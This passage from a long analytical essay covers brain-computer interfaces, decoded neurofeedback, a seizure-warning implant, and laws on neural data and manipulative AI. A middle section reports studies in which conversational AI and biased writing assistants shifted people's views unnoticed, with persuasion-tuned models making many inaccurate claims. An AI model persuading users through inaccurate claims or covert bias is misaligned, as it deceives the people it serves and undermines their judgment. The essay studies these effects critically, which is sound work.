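*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* describes the software that his researchers later developed with him at home. He can communicate by decoded speech, a cursor that he moves with his brain, decoded gestures or eye tracking, and can switch between them. Looking or pointing is useful for correcting errors because the language model doesn't influence where he looks or points. If he corrected a sentence by speaking again, the same model could make the same mistake.

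Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) turned the same man's brain activity directly into a synthetic voice, with a delay of a fraction of a second and no language model to choose the words. He could hear himself while speaking, change his intonation and sing short melodies. Listeners understood nearly 60% of the words, compared with about 4% of his unaided speech. The text system is therefore far more accurate, but both he and his listener can hear when the voice makes a mistake.

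Knowing what she meant protects a user less when the text is longer. If she gives a few words and a language model writes a polite paragraph from them, she has no exact sentence in mind to check it against. Johansson's participants defended photographs they hadn't chosen, and she might likewise accept an opinion slightly different from her own, as people sometimes do with ordinary autocomplete. A short list of alternative sentences would help more than one fluent paragraph, because the differences between them would show her which details came from the model.

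### Rewarding a hidden pattern

Neurofeedback shows people a measure of their brain activity so that they can learn to change it. In decoded neurofeedback, researchers give participants a higher score when their activity resembles a target pattern, and pay them for high scores. Participants aren't told what the target is, so unlike users of speech implants, they don't know what they are trying to achieve.

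Kazuhisa Shibata, Takeo Watanabe and colleagues introduced the method in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011). They first scanned participants looking at striped patterns tilted at one of three angles, and trained a decoder to tell the angles apart from activity in the early visual cortex. They secretly chose one angle as each participant's target.

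On later days, the participants lay in the scanner and tried to make a green disc as large as possible. The researchers told them only to do this by somehow controlling activity at the back of the brain. The decoder calculated the probability that the activity came from someone looking at stripes at the target angle, and the higher this probability, the larger the disc and the payment. No tilted stripes appeared in this stage. Brain activity varies by itself, so it sometimes resembled the target. The participants then saw a large disc, and the patterns that came before a large disc gradually became more common.

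After five or ten days of this, the ten participants had become better at recognising stripes at the target angle but not at the other two. They said they had tried strategies unrelated to stripes, and when the researchers asked them to guess the target, they did no better than chance.

The same researchers then trained people to like or dislike faces, in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States* (2016). Participants rated faces, and the researchers trained a decoder to predict the ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex. During training, participants tried to enlarge the disc while looking at faces they had rated as neutral. For twelve participants, the disc grew when the activity resembled liking, and for another twelve, when it resembled disliking. The first group came to like the faces more, and the second came to like them less.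 The ratings of six people who saw the faces without this training didn't change. Again, participants didn't work out what the disc measured.

In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (2018), Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues applied the method to 17 people who were afraid of at least two animals, such as spiders and snakes. A computer picked one of these animals as the target and kept the other for comparison, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers built the decoder without showing the participants the feared animals. They inferred each person's pattern for a spider from scans of other people who had looked at spiders.

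The participants completed five sessions in which they earned money for unknowingly producing the target pattern. Afterward, the target animal made them sweat less and caused less activity in the amygdala than before. Their reactions to the other animal didn't change in this way. But they didn't clearly report feeling less afraid.

### How strong the evidence is

Each of these experiments had between ten and thirty participants, and small studies tend to exaggerate effects. Their comparisons within each person are a strength, though, because if expectation or money had caused the changes, similar changes should have appeared for the untrained angles and the second feared animal.

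Later studies have mostly supported the method. Kaoru Amano and colleagues (2016) trained people to associate vertical stripes with red, and the participants still saw a reddish tinge in black-and-white vertical stripes months later. Cody Cushing, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues (2023) ran a double-blind trial in people with diagnosed phobias and analysed results for 18 of them. Activity in the amygdala fell for the target animal but not for the comparison animal. This replicates the earlier brain result, but it is not evidence that the patients could now handle the animals they feared. Nearly all of this research comes from overlapping teams connected with Mitsuo Kawato's laboratory in Kyoto, so the field still lacks a large independent test.

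Robert Thibault and colleagues were more sceptical in their 2018 review of brain-scan neurofeedback in general. People often learn to change their brain activity, but the evidence that this changes their behaviour is much weaker, because many experiments lacked a proper control group.

The claim that participants were unaware of the target also needs better support. Suppose ten people each choose one of three angles. If everyone is guessing, about three will be right, and researchers would need seven correct answers to reject chance by the usual standard. If five of the ten knew the target and the others guessed, the test would miss their awareness about 46% of the time. Participants' descriptions of their strategies are better evidence, since nobody who knew the answer had a reason to hide it, but some may have forgotten a fleeting thought.

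It's also uncertain how closely the participants' brain activity matched the activity produced by seeing stripes or a spider. A decoder reduces the activity of hundreds of small regions to a single score, and many different patterns produce the same score. Sadtler's monkeys easily reused patterns they already had, and people in the scanner may likewise have found a familiar pattern that scored well but didn't match. The effects were specific, which suggests that the match was close enough to matter.

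### Influence that enters through the eyes

Decoded neurofeedback doesn't fit the distinction between direct and indirect influence. The participant receives only a picture of a disc, through her eyes, so on Bublitz and Merkel's definition the influence is at least partly indirect. She knows that the disc depends on her brain activity, but she can't weigh the change in how much she likes a face, because nobody gives her a reason to like it and she doesn't know that the training is meant to change this. BrainNet's receivers, whose brains the researchers stimulated directly, could better judge what they received.

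The method works only while she keeps trying, which gives her a protection that the patient with the depression implant lacks. It takes days in a scanner, and she can leave at any time, but she has no particular reason to, since she is earning money and feels nothing unusual. A cheaper device that people used every day for some other purpose, such as a game, would weaken this protection. No such device can currently do this, because the method needs the detail a brain scanner provides.

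Researchers can't tell a participant the target without spoiling the experiment, but they can tell her beforehand what kinds of change they might aim for and which they have ruled out. Someone who agrees to "training that may alter how much you like some faces" knows far more about what she is consenting to than someone who agrees to "a task with a green disc". Someone outside the team could also hold a record of the target and check it. Because Shibata's participants could learn either to like or to dislike faces, a participant who objects after learning the target could ask for training in the opposite direction, although nobody has shown that this would restore her original opinion.

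## Advice the user reads: a seizure-warning implant and conversational AI

In 2010, Australian doctors began testing an implant that recorded a patient's brain activity. A handheld unit showed her the current risk of a seizure, and she decided what to do about it. Users of the implant were told much more than people in decoded neurofeedback, who don't know what the training is meant to change. Conversational AI also influences people through what they read or hear. The implant and conversational AI therefore both seem to leave users free to judge for themselves, but some people use that freedom far more than others.

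### A coloured light for the risk of a seizure

*Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of the device in 15 people whose seizures persisted despite medication. Surgeons laid 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a transmitter in the chest. The handheld unit showed a red light when a seizure was likely, white for an intermediate risk and blue for a low one. NeuroVista, which built the device, funded the trial.

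*Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019), written partly by company staff, describes how the engineers built the algorithm. They combined the 16 electrodes with six filters and three kinds of analysis to get 288 possible measurements, then chose for each patient the 16 that best separated the period before a seizure from the rest of the time. They had to retrain many of the algorithms about every four months.

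A warning light can catch every seizure just by always being red, and one that is red at random 30% of the time will catch about 30% of them. NeuroVista's engineers therefore compared each algorithm with a random light that spent as much time on red. An algorithm that shows red 30% of the time and catches 65% of seizures beats chance by 35 percentage points. A patient could start receiving warnings only if her algorithm beat chance and caught more than 65% of her seizures in the recordings. Eleven patients reached this stage.

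DiLorenzo and colleagues show two stretches of recording, 33 days in all, in which the light turned red fourteen times and was red before all five seizures. At least nine of the warnings were therefore either false alarms or warnings of seizures that never came, perhaps because the patient had taken a drug in time. A patient can ignore the warnings, but if she takes a pill whenever the light turns red, she can't tell false alarms from seizures the pill prevented.

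Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement*. Patient 4 had ignored the implant's advice and told them, "I just kept on doing my own thing." The patient with the depression implant cannot choose to ignore it in this way.

### Rita Leggett and Hannah Galvin

In *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 *New Yorker* article, Christine Kenneally describes two women who had opposite reactions to the device. One of them, Rita Leggett, was 49 and had a seizure about once a week. She had fallen down stairs and broken her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with part of a rib. When the light turned red, she took medication, and she stopped having seizures. She turned off the warning beep because it was too loud, but she came to rely on the light. "We were calibrated together," she said. "We became one."

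Hannah Galvin was 22 and had coped with epilepsy by thinking about it as little as possible. The implant's warning light flashed constantly, and she thought the device was faulty, according to The Star's *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* (2023). But it was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed and was greatly relieved when surgeons removed the implant.

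A hundred seizures a day is about one every 14 minutes. Even an accurate warning can be useless if it is nearly always on, because it no longer helps the patient choose when to bake, bathe or go out. Galvin also couldn't protect herself by deciding that the device was wrong, because it was right. She might have been better off with a light that ignored the smallest seizures, or with no light.

Gilbert and colleagues don't name their interviewees, but two of them give accounts very like these, so they shouldn't count as additional cases. Of the other four, three said the device had made them more confident, and the fourth was the one who ignored it. The researchers suggest that doctors might turn away volunteers who already struggle to see themselves as ill. This would have spared Galvin, but it would also let doctors decide for a patient that she can't cope with the truth about her own brain.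 Telling volunteers beforehand that they might learn of seizures they had never noticed, and letting them switch off the display, would have addressed much of the same concern.

Four months after the warnings began, Cook and colleagues found no significant change in anxiety, depression or quality of life across the group. With so few patients, they could have missed a real benefit, and an average can hide one patient's large improvement if another gets worse.

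The seizure-warning implant never stimulated the brain, yet it changed how Leggett and Galvin saw themselves. The epilepsy implant that does stimulate seems to disturb people less. Researchers who interviewed its users found no such changes, according to Neuroscience News' *Epilepsy Brain Implant Does Not Transform Patients' Sense of Self or Personality*. One likely reason is that its users don't get continuous updates on their condition. They can forget about the implant for most of the day, while Leggett and Galvin had to look at a light.

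### A device removed against its user's wishes

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending 70 million dollars. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant as long as they could, but nobody would be able to help if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the wound became infected. She didn't want to lose it, but surgeons removed it. When Kenneally met her six years later, Leggett wept and said she missed it.

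Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, followed one patient, Leggett, over six years and report lasting trauma after the device was removed. They think the company may have infringed her rights by taking away abilities that she had only with the device. Cassinadri and Ienca go further and argue that the device had become part of Leggett's mind, much as a notebook might become part of the mind of a man who can't remember. On that view, removing it harmed her mind as well as her quality of life.

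One can think the company owed her something without accepting this claim about minds. She planned her days around the light, and the company knew from the start that the trial would end. Trial agreements usually don't provide for maintaining an implant afterwards, according to the BMJ, so patients may have to accept an operation they don't want.

Leggett's case also shows that people can come to depend on advice they are free to reject. She could have ignored the red light on any given day, but after three years of reliable warnings she didn't want to, and losing them hurt her as losing a treatment would.

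### How far a conversation with AI moves people

The implant's light conveys one of three messages, while a chatbot can argue about any subject and adapt to whatever the user says next. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured what makes such arguments effective. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK took part, and 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted about nine minutes. Participants then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade.

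| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message of about 200 words | 41% to 52% greater |
| Extra training aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% greater |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 27% greater than with a basic instruction |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | About 1.6 points greater |
| Adapting arguments to personal details about the participant | Less than 1 point greater |

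For the extra training, the researchers used earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would persuade people. The chatbot then wrote several replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a small model that anyone can download was about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The software is designed to change the user, as a learned stimulation controller would be, but it can do so only through the sentences she reads.

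When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective methods, agreement rose by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first. These are large effects for a nine-minute conversation, and the models achieved them mainly by making more factual claims. People who change their minds because of evidence are using their reason, but the settings that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the most persuasive setting, the models made more than 20 checkable claims in a typical conversation, or roughly one every 25 seconds, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. A reader can doubt any of these claims, but she can't look them all up during the conversation.

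The participants were answering a survey and had nothing to lose by changing their answers, and some may have moved towards the position just to be agreeable. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people could earn money for correct quiz answers. Its 1,242 participants either took the quiz or were paid to persuade someone taking it. Each quiz taker chatted with one of these persuaders or with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the answer that the AI was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Their accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when the AI steered them towards correct answers and fell by about 15 when it steered them towards wrong ones. They were free to judge each argument and had money at stake, but they weren't good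 at telling honest advice from dishonest advice.

Those human persuaders were ordinary people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with professionals. The AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is better evidence than a survey answer because it shows a change in behavior.

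People can also gain from being persuaded. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Their belief dropped by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A fact-checker the researchers hired found almost no errors in a sample of the model's claims. The quiz and the conspiracy study used much the same technique, in which an AI answered a person's own points one by one. Whether the person ended up better informed depended on what the people running the AI had told it to do.

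### Suggestions that appear while someone writes

A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can shift their views even though, unlike an argument, it doesn't look like an attempt to persuade.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from a language model set up to favour one side. People with the biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. Their opinions had also moved in that direction when they answered a survey afterwards without the assistant, which suggests they hadn't accepted its words only to save effort.

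Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested the same idea with 2,582 people and a wider range of topics. Some participants only read the same kind of suggestions as plain text, and their attitudes changed less than those of people who wrote with the assistant. The suggestions must therefore have done more than present new arguments, and the act of writing probably mattered. The people who defended photographs they hadn't chosen later came to prefer those faces, and someone who has just written a paragraph supporting a position may likewise adopt it.

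Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased or think that it had influenced them. AK was similarly unaware and thought the surgeons were funny. Unlike AK, though, the participants had evidence on the screen, and anyone who wondered about the assistant could have typed the opening of the opposite argument to see what it suggested.

A writer who is still making up her mind also has a harder time checking the words on the screen than a speech implant user, who can usually compare them with what she meant to say.

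### Whether labels and warnings help

Telling people where a message comes from may not protect them from its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The message moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds or how accurate they judged the message to be.

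Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same for conversations about conspiracy theories. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Labels do lower trust in other settings. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in two experiments. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false. It didn't depend on whether the headline was true or whether a person had written it.

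These results fit together if we consider what readers have to take on trust. They can hardly judge a headline except by its source. The reasons in an argument for paying student athletes are equally good whoever wrote them, so it would be sensible to ignore the label. But the models in Hackenburg's experiments persuaded people with factual claims, which readers have to take on trust just as they do headlines. Readers treat these claims as part of the argument, without the doubt they would have if they saw them in a news feed.

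Even when a label makes readers doubtful, it doesn't help them tell true from false. Altay and Gilardi's participants gave lower ratings to everything labeled, whether true or false. The user of the robotic hand had a similar difficulty, because giving the artificial touch less weight would have made her ignore it when it was right as well as when it was wrong.

A warning can be more specific than a label because it can include what to watch for. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some writers beforehand that the assistant might be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Neither group's attitudes shifted less than those of people who were told nothing. Fabio Carrella and colleagues (2025) tested warnings on political advertisements matched to the reader's personality and gave the result in their paper's title, *Warning People that They Are Being Microtargeted Fails to Eliminate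 Persuasive Advantage*.

Warnings have worked in other conditions. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told teenagers that they were about to hear a talk on why teenagers shouldn't drive. Those who had ten minutes' notice changed their minds less than those who found out just before the talk began. The teenagers with more notice knew and cared about the subject, and they had time to think of objections. A person using a writing assistant has no such time, because the next suggestion appears while she is still finishing the last sentence. The protection may come from having time to prepare, so a warning without it may do little.

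### What a reader can do, and how often she does it

A reader can put off deciding, look up a claim, ask someone else or reread the message. The patient with the depression implant can also put off a decision, but she has nothing to reread or show to a friend. A chat leaves a transcript, which someone who wasn't part of the conversation can read in a different mood.

People don't seem to use these options much. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on one of its sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Many of these searches must have been trivial, with little reason to check the answer. But people rarely check sources on Wikipedia either. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2020) found that its readers clicked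 on a reference about once in every 300 page views.

People behave similarly at work, where mistakes matter more. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. About two thirds of those who used AI in their jobs said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

Low figures like these don't show that readers are helpless. Nobody can check everything, and it is reasonable to trust a source that has usually been right, as Leggett did. A few people who check a newspaper article can also protect its other readers by publishing what they find, since everyone sees the same article. This works less well when a chatbot writes a different argument for each person, because nobody else has seen the claim that misled a particular user.

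Waiting before acting helps somewhat, even for people who do nothing else. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again a month after the conversation, only 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, perhaps because people had forgotten the arguments or had gone back to friends who disagreed. But a donor or voter may have to decide in less than a month, and the people in Costello's study retained what they had learned for at least two months.

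Readers therefore have a real advantage over stimulated patients, but they mostly don't use it. The advantage would be more useful if checking took less effort. Blind users found more unreliable claims when researchers showed them where several descriptions disagreed, and a chatbot's user might do the same if an independent system marked doubtful claims as they appeared. The user would still have to trust whoever ran that system.

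### Images and sentences chosen for their effect on the brain

All these ways of checking need a claim to check. Some things people see contain no claim, and researchers can now use neural networks to design them for a particular effect on the brain.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this with monkeys in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019). They recorded from V4, a visual area that responds to curves and simple shapes, while the animals looked at pictures. They then fitted a model that used an artificial neural network to predict how strongly each recording site would respond to any picture. Because they could calculate how the prediction depended on every pixel, they could start from a random picture and improve it step by step:

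x ← x + η × (∂r/∂x)

Here x is the picture, r is the predicted response of the chosen site and η is the size of each step. Engineers would train a neural co-processor in a similar way, but they would adjust a pattern of current instead of a picture. When Bashivan and colleagues showed the finished pictures to the monkeys, the sites fired about 40% more strongly on average than they had for any natural picture. The researchers also tried to make one site fire while its neighbours stayed quiet, and partly succeeded.

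An electrode can't easily activate only selected neurons, because its current spreads. A picture can be more selective, since the eye and the earlier visual areas sort the input. So for at least one purpose, influence through the senses was more precise than direct stimulation. The monkey could avoid the response by looking away, but couldn't withhold it while looking at the picture.

Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did something similar with sentences in *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models*. Five people read 1,000 sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers used the language model GPT-2 XL to predict how strongly a sentence would activate the brain's language areas, and searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predictions. In new people, the sentences with the highest predictions produced a response about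 86% stronger than an average sentence, and those with the lowest produced one about 98% weaker. Sentences that were somewhat odd in grammar or meaning produced the strongest responses, while plain ones such as "We were sitting on the couch" produced hardly any.

A strong response in these areas seems to reflect the work of making sense of a sentence. It doesn't mean the person agrees, since she can work hard on a sentence and conclude that it's nonsense. Neither experiment changed what anyone believed or wanted, so they limit the claim about the senses in only one respect. A person can't decide how strongly her visual or language areas will react to what she sees, and someone with a good enough model can predict and choose that reaction.

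Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a judgment in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*. They altered photographs slightly so that an artificial network mistook the object for something else, such as a cat. Then they showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, neither of which looked anything like a cat, and asked which was more cat-like. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256 and they had unlimited time to look.

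The effect was small, and viewers had to choose between two pictures that looked the same, whereas most decisions give people better reasons to go on. But even with unlimited time and the whole stimulus in front of them, the viewers couldn't find out what had influenced their choice.

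## Laws on reading brain data and on influencing the mind

Lawmakers have paid more attention to devices that read the brain than to devices that change it. They usually treat brain recordings as sensitive personal information, which companies may collect or sell only under certain conditions. A company can break these rules even if no one is harmed. Fewer laws cover influence on the mind, and the most important of them, the European Union's ban on manipulative AI, applies only if the influence causes significant harm or is likely to.

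### Chile and the Emotiv headset

In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain data in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and the law to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. It therefore covers both reading from the brain and writing to it, but leaves the conditions to later legislation. The first important case was about reading.

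As a senator, Guido Girardi had campaigned for neurorights with the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste (Rainey, 2023, *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*). He bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and complained that the company stored his recordings on its servers and wouldn't let him export them without paying for a licence. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that buying a product and accepting its terms isn't consent to research, and it ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

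Girardi didn't have to show that the recordings revealed anything private or that Emotiv had used them to influence him. The remedy was simple because a company can delete a recording. A court could order a company to stop stimulating someone, but it couldn't undo a decision she had made because of the stimulation.

### Brain data in American states

Colorado passed the first American law on neural data in 2024, and California followed months later. Connecticut and Montana passed theirs in 2025 and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Delaware became the sixth state with such a law when its governor signed a privacy bill on 2 September 2026.

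| State | Main rule on neural data |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Companies need consent to process it, but only if they use it or intend to use it to identify people |
| California | People can tell companies to limit how they use it |
| Montana | Companies need express consent to collect it, disclose it or use it for marketing or research |
| Connecticut | Companies may process it only if this is reasonably necessary or the person expressly consents |
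| Vermont | People have a right to neural privacy, but the Act sets no penalties |
| Delaware, from January 2027 | Companies may sell it only with consent, and only if a service the person asked for strictly requires it |

Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes the Montana and Connecticut rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) describes the Delaware rule.

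The states also define neural data differently. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, so it leaves out a wristband like Meta's, which reads signals at the forearm. California excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so its definition covers a headset that guesses someone's mood from her EEG but not an app that guesses it from her typing. She might object equally to both.

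California has since gone further for employees. A law signed on 30 September 2026 forbids employers to collect neural data with AI surveillance tools or to use such tools to infer employees' emotions, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, carries penalties of up to $500 per violation, and exempts tools that ensure safety. This exemption is large because, according to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), employers who use the technology now often want to detect fatigue or lapses of attention, for example with headbands for truck drivers and miners.

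The early state laws were meant to protect brain data, not to regulate AI that uses it, as Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation explained in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025). They therefore do little about how a device interprets the data. In *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (2026), Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov give the example of a brain signal linked to frustration, which a language model might interpret as a request for help, a wish to change tasks or a sign of discomfort. A company could have the user's full consent to process the signal and still attribute to her a request she did not make. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov want the law to recognise such inferences separately from the data.

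These laws also do little about stimulation. An implant that adjusts itself to brain activity has to record that activity, so a privacy law may stop its maker from selling a record of the patient's moods, but it doesn't limit the current the implant delivers. A stimulator that runs on fixed settings may record nothing, in which case there is no data for the law to protect.

### A federal study that hasn't begun

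The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including the misuse of neural data, but only case by case, and that it can't directly regulate medical devices.

In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2925*, 2025). Its opening statement comes closer to addressing influence than most state laws do, because it warns that companies can use neural data to shape people's behaviour, emotions and decisions. The Act would order the FTC to study the subject and report within a year, and would have the White House science office issue guidance on federal agencies' own use of neurotechnology, according to Inside Privacy (2025). The sponsors therefore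 overstated its effect when they claimed, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data*, that it would establish a federal standard.

The bill was still in committee in mid-2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors may have a better chance if they reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November and that their senators re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December.

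### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act regulates influence itself, whether or not anyone collects brain data. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans an AI practice if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
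3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, someone takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to her, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Recital 29, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, warns that machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality could make such manipulation easier because they give more control over the stimuli people receive. It also allows for lawful medical treatment, for example with the patient's explicit consent, and for ordinary advertising.

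The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, include the example of a game that players control with a headset that detects brain activity. The AI secretly trains a player's brain so that it can infer private information, such as bank details, in a way that could seriously harm her. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover brain interfaces in general if they are safe and respect privacy and autonomy. The headset in the example reads brain activity, and the training changes the player without sending current into her head, as in decoded neurofeedback.

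### An implant that encourages shopping

To see how the ban would work for a write-in interface, suppose an implant treats low mood by stimulating the brain's reward system, and its maker has a secret agreement with an online shop. When a user browses the shop, the software adds pulses too weak for her to feel, using data from earlier users to choose the ones most likely to be followed by a purchase. She would buy something on 10 of every 100 visits without the pulses, but she buys on 12 with them. If she visits 100 times a year and spends 20 euros per purchase, the pulses cost her 40 euros a year.

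The implant easily meets the first condition because its software learned its strategy from data. A simpler implant might not, because the Act's definition of AI doesn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. For example, an engineer could program an implant to stimulate whenever the user opens the shop's app, and the effect on her could be the same. Most of today's clinical stimulators, which follow thresholds, might also fall outside the definition.

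The pulses are probably subliminal, since she can't feel them. Recital 29 gives sounds, images and video as examples, not currents, but the list isn't exhaustive and the recital mentions brain interfaces. If she felt a tingle, regulators could call the technique manipulative instead, because the recital includes influences that people notice but can't control or resist.

The company might argue that she could still make an informed decision because she saw the price and the description, but she didn't know that a pulse had made the product more appealing. It could argue more strongly that a rise from 10 purchases to 12 isn't an appreciable impairment, and an effect this small might well fail the third condition. Denying that it meant to distort her choices wouldn't help the company, because a practice that has that effect is covered even without intent.

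The fourth condition is hard to prove. Two of her 12 purchases happened because of the pulses, but neither she nor the company can tell which two. Regulators would have to compare visits with and without pulses. The company probably has that data, because its software needed it to learn.

The case is weakest on harm. Losing 40 euros a year isn't a significant harm for most people, though it could be for someone in debt or for a user who loses control of their impulsive spending. The guidelines allow regulators to consider cumulative effects, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. If 10,000 people had the implant, they would lose 400,000 euros a year in total, and a regulator could argue that this is significant harm to a group. It is uncertain whether a court would add up small losses this way.

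So a company could secretly change what someone wants, for its own profit, and perhaps stay within Article 5. Other European laws would probably cover it. Consumer law forbids practices that materially distort buying decisions, even without significant harm, and data protection law would apply to the recordings. But these laws would treat the implant much like a misleading advertisement. Requiring harm makes sense for chatbots and advertisements, which influence people constantly and mostly harmlessly. It makes less sense for electrical stimulation of the reward system, because nobody needs that to sell things.

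### What device approval covers

To sell a brain implant, a company also has to satisfy medical regulators. In the United States, the FDA requires reasonable assurance that a high-risk device is safe and effective for its stated use. The maker can't advertise it for a different use or make important changes without going back to the agency. Medtronic needed approval for adaptive stimulation even though the hardware was already implanted in patients. The maker of the shopping implant couldn't lawfully add its sales pulses in a routine update, because increasing sales is outside the device's stated use of treating low mood.

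Approval is therefore a stronger safeguard against secret changes than any of the privacy laws, but regulators base it on the balance of medical benefit and risk. They would count impulsive spending as a side effect if patients reported it, yet a small shift in which brand patients buy would hardly show up in a trial that measures mood. Approval also doesn't guarantee that a patient can tell when she is being stimulated, see a record of the pulses or keep the implant after its maker goes bankrupt. And doctors may use an approved device for purposes the FDA hasn't reviewed.

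Products that claim no medical benefit are harder to classify. The EU applies its medical-device rules to non-medical equipment that sends electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. That wording doesn't include ultrasound, which Merge Labs hopes to use, or devices that act through the senses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to sleep headbands that monitor EEG and play sounds in response. AI that used such sounds to manipulate a sleeping person could still fall under Article 5, which doesn't depend on how the influence reaches the person.

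### Vermont's abandoned rule on bypassing decisions

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) came closest to regulating write-in interfaces specifically. It recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity and from unauthorised changes to mental functions critical to personality. It also recognises a right to change one's mind about neurotechnology, which would help someone who wanted to stop using an implant more than someone who, like Rita Leggett, wanted to keep hers. The Act doesn't define any of its terms, require a particular form of consent or set a penalty.

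The Vermont General Assembly had started with a much stronger bill. It defined "consciousness bypass" as using electrical or optical stimulation to manipulate a person's brain activity without their awareness. Manufacturers would have needed specific written consent before anyone used their interfaces to bypass a person's conscious decisions, with separate consent for each category of action. Users could have withdrawn consent at least as easily as they gave it, and consent that a company obtained through a bypass wouldn't have counted. Each violation could have carried a penalty of up to $10,000.

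Unlike Article 5, this rule didn't require harm. The shopping implant would have broken it at the first pulse, even if the user had saved money. The rule would still have allowed treatment like the UCSF patient's, because she could have agreed in writing to one category of unfelt pulses without approving each of the 300 a day.

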